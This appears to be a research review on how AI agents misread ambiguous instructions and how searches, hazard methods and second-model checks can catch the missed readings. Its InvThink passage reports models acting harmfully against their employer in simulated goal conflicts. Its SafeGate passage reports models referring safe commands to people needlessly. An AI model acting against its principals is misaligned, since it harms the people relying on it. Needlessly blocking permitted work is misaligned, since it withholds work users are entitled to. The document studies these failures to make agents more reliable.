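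*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* attributes part of the effect to a more general habit. When people divide probability among items on a list, they seem to start from equal shares and adjust too little. Across five studies, people's estimates depended on how the researchers divided the possibilities. The bias shrank when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Other explanations, such as people failing to think of unlisted causes, could not fully account for the results.

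On this account, splitting the listed readings more finely would make "something else" look less likely. If every option gets an equal share of the probability, "something else" gets a third when the list has two readings and a sixth when it has five. If all five readings delete the duplicates, the user may feel safer even though the list still omits the merge.

A replication of related experiments gives moderate support. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated studies from Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, on how the division of possibilities affects probability estimates. They called the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in the original. They did not repeat the fault-tree experiment, which measured people's estimates rather than how carefully they act.

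### What people do after answering a question

In *Is That Clear?* (November 2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues studied how 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant gave half of the participants a recommendation at once and asked the other half two clarifying questions first. Each person made three decisions, and two of the three recommendations broke a requirement that was still visible on the screen.

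In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it or have someone else do it, then recommend a lock that fit the answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
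| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faults that participants named when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Faults that participants later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The other three were statistically significant.

Participants seem to have become more willing to accept recommendations in general, without becoming much worse at telling good ones from bad. Without questions, they accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and after questions the gap was 24 points. Some of the extra acceptance was beneficial, because the recommendations fit people's preferences better after the questions, and requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% of cases to 11%. But participants also accepted more of the faulty recommendations.

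The increase came mostly from faults in the topics that the assistant had asked about. After questions, participants accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in one of those topics and 43% when it was elsewhere, which is close to the 39% for people who got no questions. The contacts example is of the riskier kind, because the agent asked how to find duplicates, followed the answer, and then made its mistake about what to do with them.

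Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or people may read less closely when a recommendation visibly follows their own choice. Participants who had answered questions felt less need to double-check, but they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check chatbots' answers out of routine, largely regardless of how much they trust them. If that is right, stable trust ratings offer little reassurance, because the routine can weaken anyway. About four in five of Zheng's participants had said that they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

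*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar effect for explanations. People relied more on AI-generated answers, and were worse at detecting errors in them, when they had a language model's explanation than when they had only the source document. They did not trust the explanation more than the document.

These studies don't test a divergence check directly. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the fault broke a written requirement, so a participant could find it by comparing two texts. A user whose intended reading is missing has no written requirement to compare with the plan and has to notice that it conflicts with a wish they never stated. But people who stand to lose their own data would probably look harder than participants choosing imaginary earbuds. The experiment also always included questions, so it doesn't show how people respond when an agent reports finding no ambiguity.

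### When a check is worse than none

A check with false reassurance is worse than no check if people's lost caution lets through more harm than the check prevents. Let $b$ be the share of all harm that the check prevents, $a_0$ the share of the remaining harm that gets past a user without the check, and $a_1$ the share that gets past a user who has been reassured. The check makes things worse when

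$$(1-b)\,a_1 > a_0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b < 1 - \frac{a_0}{a_1}.$$

As a rough illustration, with Zheng and colleagues' acceptance rates for faulty recommendations (39% and 52%), the check would do more harm than good if it prevented less than 25% of the harm. Using the 60% rate for topics the assistant had asked about, instead of 52%, raises that threshold to 35%. The check in the earlier example prevented 72% of harmful misreadings, well above both thresholds.

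But a reassured user may also overlook mistakes unrelated to misreading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 equally harmful mistakes, of which 300 are misreadings and the rest are broken instructions and slips. The check prevents 72% of the misreadings, or 216, and leaves 784 mistakes. If 52% of those get past the user, about 408 do harm. Without the check, 39% of the 1,000 would get past the user, and 390 would do harm. A check that works well on misreadings can therefore leave the user slightly worse off if misreadings are a small share of the mistakes. Because $b$ measures harm and not the number of mistakes, it is lower still if the check misses severe misreadings more often.

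The user's caution matters only if it could have prevented or repaired the damage. If an agent immediately and permanently deletes the contacts, a careless check afterwards does no further harm. Reassurance is harmful when it leads the user to approve a plan without reading it, or to notice the loss only after the last backup has expired.

People may also take bigger risks because they feel protected. Slovic and colleagues point out that dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then did so much more damage that average yearly losses were larger than before the dams existed. Something similar could happen if a developer sees an agent pass its checks for a month and then gives it access to live data. A check that prevents 72% of the harm per job leaves 28%, so total harm rises if the user hands over more than about three and a half times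 as many equally risky jobs. The user would have to weigh that harm against the value of the extra jobs.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should show which requirements it has checked and which assumptions remain open. They warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make matters worse, but they didn't test either idea. Showing open assumptions would help only with the ones the agent has noticed. In the contacts example, the agent could not have written "I am assuming that you don't want a merge", but it could have written "I will delete 70 entries, including any notes in them".

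## Can a deliberate search bring out the missing readings?

Before asking its question, the agent in the contacts example could have searched for a reading missing from its list, which contained only "delete by name" and "delete by email". Security teams call this kind of search *red-teaming* when they attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A new reading counts if the user could plausibly have meant it and it leads to a different result from every reading already listed. "Merge each pair" meets both conditions, but "Delete every contact who has a twin" doesn't count because the user is unlikely to have meant it.

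Deliberate searches bring out readings that a model leaves off its first list, but models trained to search do best on the kinds of gap they were trained on. Searches that start from possible harm make agents more reliable, though researchers have mostly measured whether the agent did the job correctly, not which readings it found.

### Training a model to fill the gaps

A searcher can read a finished list and add to it. In early 2025, Saparina and Lapata, in *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (2025), trained a small model to do this for database questions. They trained this *infilling model* as follows:

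1. Another small model lists the readings of a question.
2. The system turns each reading into a query, runs it, and compares the results with those of the known correct queries.
3. If a known reading is missing from the results, the infilling model learns to write it. If none is missing, it learns to reply that the list is complete.

They trained it on about 5,000 questions in the style of AmbiQT, a collection of artificial ambiguities created mostly by giving databases overlapping names. For example, a singer's "name" might mean the column `artist_name` or `performer_name`. They also tested it on AMBROSIA, where people wrote the questions. The table shows the share of ambiguous questions for which the system found every known reading.

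| Method | AmbiQT | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| List from a prompt | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| The model corrects its own list | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Infilling model trained on AmbiQT | 53.2% | 18.8% |
| Infilling model trained on AMBROSIA | 30.0% | 30.5% (131 questions) |

The infilling model doubled coverage on questions like those in its training data and barely changed it on the others. When the researchers trained it on AMBROSIA instead, AMBROSIA showed the larger gain. Errors in the queries hide some of the model's successes, since even with human-written readings the system got every result right for only 49.0% of AMBROSIA's questions. Still, the pattern suggests that a model trained to fill in missing readings mostly learns which ones are usually missing for the kind of question it was trained on.

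That would be useful to a developer who already knows what an agent's lists tend to miss. It would help less with the contacts, because a model trained on overlapping column names might well add "match by phone number" but omit the reading in which "remove" doesn't mean "delete". If it then replied that the list was complete, that would be little evidence that no readings were missing.

Self-correction made the lists worse because the prompt required the model to keep valid readings and add missing ones at the same time, and the model threw out valid readings. The infilling model could only add readings. An agent should probably also start by only collecting candidates, then judge them in a separate step.

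### Rewarding a model for covering more

Saparina and Lapata's later method, from November 2025, instead uses rewards to train one model to write the whole list of readings. Their 4-billion-parameter model found every known reading for 3.8% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions before training and 74.1% after. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from March 2026, reached 16.0% with the same prompt and high reasoning effort.

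Learning AMBROSIA's conventions, such as which columns a correct answer includes, may explain some of that lead but can't explain most of it. GPT-5.4 found the correct answer to 82% of the clear questions, and ambiguous questions have 2.3 known answers on average. If it had listed every reading and answered each one that reliably, it would have found all the known answers to roughly $0.82^{2.3}$, or 63%, of the ambiguous questions.

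The training also carried over to new data better than infilling did. On AmbiQT, which the model had not seen, full coverage rose from 9.3% to 49.1%. Ordinary training on correct examples left it at 9.1%.

The drawback is that the trained model gives unnecessary extra answers to clear questions. In a set of questions about short passages, only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions were correct. The figure was almost the same before training, so the penalty for extra answers had not fixed the problem.

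The mix of training questions had a large effect too. Saparina and Lapata trained the model on three ambiguous questions for every clear one. When they kept the original mix, in which most questions were clear, full coverage on AMBROSIA fell to 9.2%, while the share of correct answers on clear questions rose from 74.7% to 81.7%. Developers can therefore change how readily the model produces a second reading by changing the mix.

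### Putting a blank in the sentence

A searcher can also alter the instruction slightly and see what other readings the model gives. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model for two readings of "Show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots", and it gave two sentences with the same meaning. When they inserted a placeholder for a hidden word just before "pilots", the model gave two different readings, one including all the pilots and the other only those who speak Spanish.

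The researchers also looked at the model's internal activity and found that the placeholder had activated a feature associated with starting a new point in a text. When they strengthened that feature without changing the sentence, the model again gave both readings. It could evidently produce the second reading, but needed something to make it treat "pilots" as a separate item.

This is one worked example, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often a placeholder works. For their larger experiments they used a different prompt, in which they gave the model two solved examples and told it that the question had two readings, which an agent doesn't know in advance.

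For the contacts, the agent could blank out the verb and complete "___ the duplicate contacts". It would probably soon come up with "merge", along with "export", "tag" and "call". But the blank removes the only word that specifies what the user wants done, so the agent would then have to check which of these actions "remove" could mean.

### Working back from a bad outcome

In a *premortem*, the searcher assumes that the job has already gone badly and works out why. For the contacts, it might go like this:

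1. A month from now, the user is upset because something they needed is gone.
2. The agent checks what the 70 entries it plans to delete contain that the remaining ones don't. It finds notes in 25 of them.
3. It asks what "remove the duplicate contacts" would mean to someone who wanted to keep those notes. The answer is to merge each pair.

The second step contributes most to finding the missing reading, and the agent can take it without having thought of a merge. But the agent has to look at the data. If it only imagines what might go wrong, it could easily settle on "I deleted the wrong people", which leads back to the choice between name and email.

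Some evidence suggests that thinking about harm first changes what models do. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list possible harms, analyze their consequences and set themselves constraints before responding. In simulated companies where a model's goals conflicted with its employer's, Qwen3-8B acted harmfully in 7% of trials with no special prompt, 2% when prompted to use this method, and none after training on it. But these are mostly cases where a model knows an action is harmful and takes it anyway, and the researchers didn't measure whether the models found more readings. Their training examples listed only 2.4 harms per request on average.

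*SIMMER* (2026) comes closer to the agent's situation. It tests a prompt that takes a model through structured checks for possible failures before it writes a plan. Across 100 tasks, GPT-5.4's plans had an average of 1.48 fewer failures with these checks. Irreversible failures averaged 0.55 per plan without the checks and fell by 0.18, or about a third, with them. The 95% confidence interval for that drop is 0.02 to 0.35, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to nearly two thirds.

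### Guide words for each part of the request

Engineers have a more methodical way to look for problems, called the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as a structured examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or hinder efficient operation. The IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is an international standard for it.

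The engineers take each feature of a process, such as the flow through a pipe, and use a fixed set of *guide words* to ask how it could deviate from the plan. The words include "more", "less", "part of", "as well as", "reverse" and "other than". Risky Thinking's *Guide Words* points out that the method also works outside industry.

An agent can search for readings by applying the same words to each verb and object in the instruction and asking how the user's meaning might differ from what the agent has assumed. Here, the agent has assumed that it should delete one entry from each pair.

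| Part of the request | Guide word | Question | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove | part of | Should only part of each duplicate go? | Delete the repeated details and keep the rest |
| remove | as well as | Should something else happen too? | Copy the notes to the entry that stays, then delete the other |
| remove | other than | Could this mean something besides deleting? | Move the duplicates to an archive |
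| remove | reverse | Could this mean the opposite? | Restore entries deleted earlier |
| duplicate | more | Is the test for a duplicate broader? | Treat "Bob Lee" and "Robert Lee" as one person |
| duplicate | less | Is the test narrower? | Count only entries that match in every field |
| contacts | part of | Does this cover only some contacts? | Leave the shared directory alone |

The first two rows both describe a merge. The guide words led to this reading because they forced a question about "remove", a word whose meaning was left unquestioned in both listed readings. If a model simply adds readings to the list, nothing in particular prompts it to re-examine that word.

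The example is easier than real life, because anyone who fills in this table already knows about the notes. The agent can use guide words to decide where to look, but it still has to come up with the answer. An agent that hadn't thought of the notes could answer "as well as" with "delete their call history too" and still miss the notes.

*ARGOS* (2026) criticizes the common practice of automating hazard analysis for robots from a fixed list of the robot's functions. Users can ask for almost anything, so a risky combination may not be on that list. Applying guide words to the instruction avoids part of this problem, because the parts to question come from the user's request.

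### Agents that argue against their own actions

The most relevant experiment on software agents is from November 2026. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, describe BlackSwan, a procedure that an agent runs before any action that would change something:

1. The agent states what the action should achieve.
2. It writes down up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong.
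3. It looks for evidence on each doubt, using only actions that read data. If the evidence confirms a doubt, it rewrites the action.

The prompt lists five kinds of mistake, which resemble guide words. The action may affect the wrong thing, cover only some of what the user named, use a wrong value or operation, fail to account for something already in the environment, or omit something the task's wording asks for. For example, an agent splitting a dinner bill among the attendees might confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest canceled.

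The researchers tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. On its 417 harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% with no such check and 84.7% with BlackSwan. With a rival method that looks for evidence in favor of each action, the completion rate was 63.5% in the researchers' own version and 69.8% in the figures published by the method's developers.

Writing the doubts down before looking at any new evidence also helped. With the model's reasoning mode off, the agent completed 81.6% of tasks when it wrote its doubts down first and 72.7% when it formed them while looking. Oh and colleagues think that a model doing both at once tends to raise only the doubts that seem easy to settle. Writing down in advance what had to be true for the action to be right helped less (76.0%).

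Omissions were still the most common error. The agent with BlackSwan missed 16.1 necessary changes per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for the rival method. A check on proposed actions is unlikely to catch an action the agent never proposes, although BlackSwan also checks what is still undone before the agent ends a task.

BlackSwan might have saved the notes. An agent about to delete 70 entries could suspect that some hold information found nowhere else, read them, and confirm it. But the doubt "the user may have meant a merge" would not have stopped the agent, because the prompt tells the model to defer any doubt that is only about another reading of the task's wording, and a deferred doubt does not block the action. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't resolve genuine ambiguity, and suggest that an agent ask the user when the same doubt keeps coming back.

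If the evidence still confirms a doubt after three rewrites, the agent runs the last version anyway. That rule would also need to change before anyone used this on a real address book.

Each AppWorld task has a fixed set of correct outcomes, so these gains show that agents find facts they had missed, but they are weaker evidence that agents find missed readings. In the contacts example, an agent that found the notes would probably think of merging the duplicates. But if the user wanted the duplicates archived, the address book might contain nothing to suggest that reading.

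### Too many readings and too many questions

A determined search also produces readings that nobody would mean, such as restoring old entries when the user said "remove". Even if the agent gives each one a weight low enough to seem harmless, the weights add up.

In the earlier calculation, the agent should ask if the readings under which deleting is wrong have a combined weight above $1/60$. Suppose the search turns up $k$ far-fetched readings and the agent gives each a weight of 0.5%. It will ask whenever

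$$0.005\,k > \tfrac{1}{60},$$

which is true from the fourth far-fetched reading onward. At that point the agent asks about every clean-up, however clear the request, and only because it searched harder. So it matters a great deal whether a far-fetched reading gets 0.5% or 0.001%, and there is little reason to think that models can tell such small probabilities apart.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of over-asking in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. In their SafeGate system, GPT-4o fills in a grid of 12 cells before a robot acts on a command. The grid covers three sources of hazard (the command, the surroundings and the person being served) and four kinds of consequence for each (physical, psychological, operational and later). SafeGate then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or refer it to a person.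 The researchers compared SafeGate with models that made the same decision from a single prompt.

| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands referred to a person | Safe commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 28.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 0% | 91.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single prompt | 0% | 71.7% | 79.5% |

The grid cut GPT-4o's needless referrals by nine tenths, but it also cut the useful ones by more than two thirds. Gemini referred safe commands more often than ambiguous ones, so its questions did not indicate that a command was unclear. Both are older models. The current models in the SpecBridge tests rarely asked needless questions, but they also left out many readings, so the trade-off probably remains.

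An agent can avoid some needless questions by dropping any reading that gives the same result as one already listed, or that the conversation or the user's files rule out. It can also combine several doubts in one question. For example, "Should I keep the notes from the entries I delete?" covers merging, copying the notes and archiving, so the user doesn't have to read a list of seven options.

### When to stop looking

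A search for readings has no natural end, so developers usually set a limit. Oh and colleagues allow five doubts per action. *PreFlect* (2026) has a model criticize an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and tells the model to flag at most two critical errors. Saparina and Lapata allow five readings, but about 7% of the questions in a general-knowledge collection they also tried had more than five, and one had 41.

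Guide words seem to offer a better stopping point, because the agent can finish the table, but a finished table can still leave out readings. Seven guide words applied to three parts of the request make 21 questions. The agent could ask all 21 and write down only one reading for a cell that has several.

The stakes are a better guide to how long to search than any fixed number. Let $q$ be the chance that one more round of searching finds the reading the user meant, $L$ the loss this would prevent, and $c$ the time and effort the round takes, measured in the same units as $L$. The search is worth continuing while $qL > c$. With the values from the earlier calculation, and a round that takes as much time and effort as a question, the agent should continue while $q$ is above $1/60$, a threshold that falls as the stakes rise.

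A developer can estimate $q$ from past searches in which users confirmed what they had meant, but the agent can't determine it from its own list.

When the agent does stop, it can tell the user where it has looked. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives instructions for a model that analyzes hazards with an engineer. The model must name areas where it may have missed something and ask the engineer for further scenarios. An agent could similarly write, "I considered how to match the entries and what to do with their notes. Is there anything else in these contacts that you need to keep?" A similar warning did not help enough in the fault-tree experiments, so this may have limited effect. A question about what to keep may work better than "anything else?", because the user can answer it without guessing how the agent might misunderstand them.

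### Testing a search with planted readings

A developer who wants to know how well a search works needs cases in which the missing reading is known. One way is to plant them:

1. Collect instructions that each have a known harmful misreading, along with the reading that would have prevented the harm.
2. Give the searcher a list from which that reading is missing.
3. Run the search and compare results, not wording. "Merge the pairs" and "combine each pair and keep all the details" should count as the same find.
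4. Mix in instructions whose lists lack nothing, and count how often the searcher reports a gap anyway.

Without the last step, a searcher that always reports dozens of readings would seem to perform very well. Including complete lists also keeps the searcher from learning to assume that every list is missing something.

A search can get a perfect score on a small test and still miss some readings. If it recovers all 20 readings planted in a test, the developer can be 95% confident only that its recovery rate on such readings is above 86%, because a search with an 86% recovery rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$).

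Planted readings can also help estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose the search recovers 16 of 20 planted readings and also finds 8 real ones that nobody had known about. If real readings are as easy to find as planted ones, the 8 are 80% of the total:

$$\frac{8}{16/20} = 10.$$

About two real readings would then remain. But if real readings are only half as easy to find, the 8 are 40% of the total, so there are 20 in all and 12 remain. The developer would see the same test results in both cases.

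Readings that an agent misses in real use are probably harder to find than planted ones. Someone had to think of each planted reading, so the test leaves out those that are hard to think of. The test is easier still if the developer makes it by crossing a reading off the agent's own list, because the model has already produced that reading. A fairer test would separately score the readings that the model left out on its own.

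Planted hazards can also be too obvious. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands in its test, but neither GPT-4o nor Gemini accepted any with a single prompt. The test therefore couldn't show whether the grid helped find hazards a model would otherwise miss.

Real incidents make better test material. The developer can go back to the moment before the damage, give the searcher only what the agent could have known then, and see whether it finds the reading or fact that mattered. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a similar rule when it turns failed runs into warnings for later ones. The trouble must be something a model could foresee at that step, without hindsight. For the mirror project that lost 48,218 files, a fair test would let the searcher inspect the old copy for links but would not mention them. It would also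 need a model trained before the incident became public, because a newer one may have learned the outcome in training.

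## Does a second model notice what the first one missed?

Before deleting anything, the agent in the contacts example could give the instruction to a second model. If that model lists "merge each pair" as a possible reading, the agent can compare the results and ask the user about the notes. If the second model also takes "remove" to mean "delete", the two lists match and the user loses the notes anyway.

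A second model probably notices a good share of the readings the first one missed, but far fewer than it would if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Researchers have rarely measured missed readings directly, so most of the evidence comes from quiz questions, true-or-false claims and text labels.

### Three ways to use a second model

In a *blind* design, the second model gets the instruction and the context but not the first model's list. It writes its own list, and the agent merges the two, dropping any reading that would lead to the same result as one already listed.

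In a *critic* design, the second model sees the first model's list of readings and looks for what is missing. A critic can notice that every reading on the list deletes something, which a model that hasn't seen the list can't. But the list also steers the critic toward similar readings. A critic that reads "by name" and "by email" will easily think of "by phone number" and stop there.

In a *plan-only* design, the second model sees only the plan, or preferably the exact script, and writes the request that the plan would fulfill. The agent compares this request with the user's. For the contacts, the second model might write "Delete one entry from each pair that shares an email address, along with its notes". The user never mentioned notes, so the agent has a reason to ask about them even if it hasn't thought of a merge. But the second model could also write "Delete the duplicate contacts",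 which sounds just like the original request.

A plan-only check examines the reading the agent is about to act on, so it could catch the script that compared only the part of each email address before the @ sign. It is less useful for finding the intended reading, because if the user wanted the duplicates archived, nothing in a deletion script would suggest it. A blind model or a critic could suggest archiving, but neither checks what the agent does afterwards.

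### A checker can follow the work it checks

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when a model is given faulty work along with the request it was meant to fulfill. They gave three models 903 incorrect programs that people had written for programming contests, each with its problem description and no warning that the program was wrong. For each program, each model wrote a formal specification, a mathematically precise statement of what the program should do. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. Since every program was wrong, a specification faithful to the description should have made the proof fail.

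The models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 cases, the wrong program passed the specification. By the researchers' automated classification, 111 of those specifications had copied the program's mistake and 74 were too weak to expose it. Of GPT-5.5's 33 such specifications, 27 had copied the mistake.

A checker can therefore be misled by the work it is checking, though this was uncommon in this study. The 111 misled specifications were about 6% of the 1,730 that followed the rules of the specification language. Far more were wrong in some other way or too complex to classify.

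Having the model work out the requirements from the description before it saw the program hardly helped. The number of faithful specifications rose from 676 to 680. Further rounds of feedback and revision raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after them. An agent that uses a blind second list should therefore probably not let the second model revise that list after seeing the first one.

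Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, an earlier method that somewhat resembles the plan-only design. A model works through the program, describes in everyday language what is true at each point, and judges whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and only 6.4% of wrong ones. A version that also traced loops step by step accepted 34% of the wrong ones, so a longer description isn't always better. The formal specifications did much worse at this task, largely because the verifier couldn't prove many correct programs correct, so the gap doesn't measure how often a checker is misled.

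Contest problems state their requirements in detail, so the study shows how well a checker keeps to a stated requirement, which is easier than thinking of an unstated one. An instruction as short as "remove the duplicate contacts" gives the checker less to compare the plan with, so it may accept the plan more readily.

Using a model as its own critic carries another risk. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether 10 models applied 491 concepts the same way when writing and when judging, and found that consistency varied a lot between models. In a clinical test with mistakes that physicians had confirmed, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes this, but a model that understands "remove" the same way in both roles could plausibly approve its own reading.

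### How often two models miss the same reading

Suppose two models miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the valid readings. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is zero if one model's misses reveal nothing about the other's. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept, and the formula applies in the same way to omissions. To derive it, we score each reading 1 if a model misses it and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two models' scores is $P(\text{both miss}) - p_1p_2$, and the standard deviation of each model's score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives the formula.

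If two models each miss 20% of readings and their misses are independent, both miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of readings. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, we multiply that by the product of the standard deviations, 0.16, which adds 4.8 percentage points and brings the total to 8.8%.

| First model misses | Second model misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
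| 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 7.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 5.6% |

If the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second model finds 56% of the readings that the first one missed (11.2 out of 20), compared with 80% if their misses were independent.

The table also shows that a developer should look for a second model that misses few readings and whose misses correlate weakly with the first model's. Cutting the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the joint misses from 8.8% to 7.2%. Replacing the second model with one that misses half as many readings lowers them to 5.6%, even if the correlation stays at 0.3.

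Two models' misses can be correlated even if the models share no training data. Suppose a quarter of readings are hard, and each model misses 60% of the hard readings and one in fifteen of the rest. Each model then misses 20% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both models miss about 9.3% of all readings, compared with 4% if their misses were independent overall, because the misses are concentrated in the hard readings. The merge reading is probably a hard one, since nothing in the wording suggests it.

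### The evidence on correlation

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

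Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they were from different companies. A developer who picks the two best models may therefore get two that make the same mistakes. Similarly, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports an exploratory comparison in which GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

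Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a second model from another family helps. They had 15 models from five families judge the same claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used two kinds of probe to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
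| Both accept a false claim, first kind | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both accept a false claim, second kind | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how many errors they shared, partly because the formula's correlation term accounted for only about half of those errors. The modest drop in correlation therefore reduced shared errors by about one percentage point. Two families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and both were less accurate. Without those two models, the reduction was still about one point with one kind of probe and zero with the other.

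Individual pairs differed far more than this, with shared errors ranging from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. On average, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. If omissions behaved the same way, a second list would reduce a 20% miss rate to about 12%.

Adding more models has diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, which makes the task closer to reading an instruction than trivia questions are. With $k$ models and an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the panel is worth

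$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. The most strongly correlated pair came from two different companies, Anthropic and Google. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

A list of readings doesn't depend on a majority vote, though, because one model is enough to add a reading. The majority vote and the best single model were each wrong on 28% of Kohli's 1,000 items, but all nine models were wrong on only 5.1%. An agent should therefore merge the models' lists and keep a reading even if only one model proposed it. The 5.1% would probably be higher for instructions, because Kohli's task had only three possible answers, and nine models that vary at all will often cover the right one.

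### Why some studies find so little overlap

These results can be consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that a larger Llama model repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. The findings seem to conflict, but the studies measure different things, and a single set of hypothetical numbers can fit both.

Suppose the first model gives the same wrong answer in every sample to each of 100 questions, and the second model gets 60 of them right and 40 wrong. On 24 of those 40, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, and on 10 of the 24 it does so in every sample. Kim and colleagues would count only the questions that both models got wrong and report 60% agreement (24 of 40). Tan and colleagues would start from all 100 questions, count only the shared errors that the second model repeated in every sample, and report 10% (10 of 100).

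The 40 is the useful number for omissions. If both models leave out a reading, it stays missing regardless of what else the second model lists, so it doesn't matter whether they gave the same wrong answer. Neither 60% nor 9.6% is an estimate of how often a second list will fail.

The models and tasks differ as well. The 9.6% comes from one pair with a much larger second model, while Kim and colleagues averaged over many pairs. Multiple-choice questions can also lead several models to the same tempting option, and the true-or-false claims that Gorbett and colleagues used have only one possible wrong answer each. Gorbett and colleagues caution that their rates aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, but the figures are fairly close when both count shared errors as a share of all items. By that measure, the rate was 6.2% in Gorbett and colleagues' study with one kind of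 probe, and 9.2% and 17.7% on the two leaderboards.

None of these tasks is open-ended. The model judges a claim it is given, whereas a model listing readings has to think of each one. Omissions could be more correlated between models than these errors are, because models tend to leave out whatever the wording doesn't suggest.

### When models agree with each other more than with people

Two studies compared models' interpretations with people's. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explain why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models could choose among five causes, such as a calculation slip or a gap in understanding, or reply that the excerpt didn't contain enough information.

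On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76–0.78 with each other but only 0.52–0.60 against the labels that two people had settled on after discussion. The models' majority vote scored 0.57 against those labels, no better than the best single model.

Whatever the right label was, the models' most common error was to diagnose a gap in understanding. People decided that 21 of the excerpts contained too little information, but each model reached that conclusion for only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, the recording broke off before the student finished answering, and all three models still diagnosed a gap in understanding. A second model with the same tendency would not stop an agent from settling on one reading of an unclear instruction.

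The human labels are also open to dispute. Before discussing their labels, the two people agreed at only 0.59, about as well as the models agreed with the final labels. All three models worked from the same written rules and the same 17 examples, which could have pushed their labels in the same direction.

Database questions provide similar evidence. Xu and colleagues found 17 questions in the BIRD benchmark on which all four of their models chose the same valid reading and the people who wrote the benchmark had chosen the other. One question was how many banned cards had a white border. The benchmark's answer was 258, the number of rows, and the models' answer was 89, the number of distinct cards. An agent that compared these models' answers would have found complete agreement on a question with two valid answers.

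Disagreement between models is more informative. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured the models' disagreement about a text as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. This measure is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

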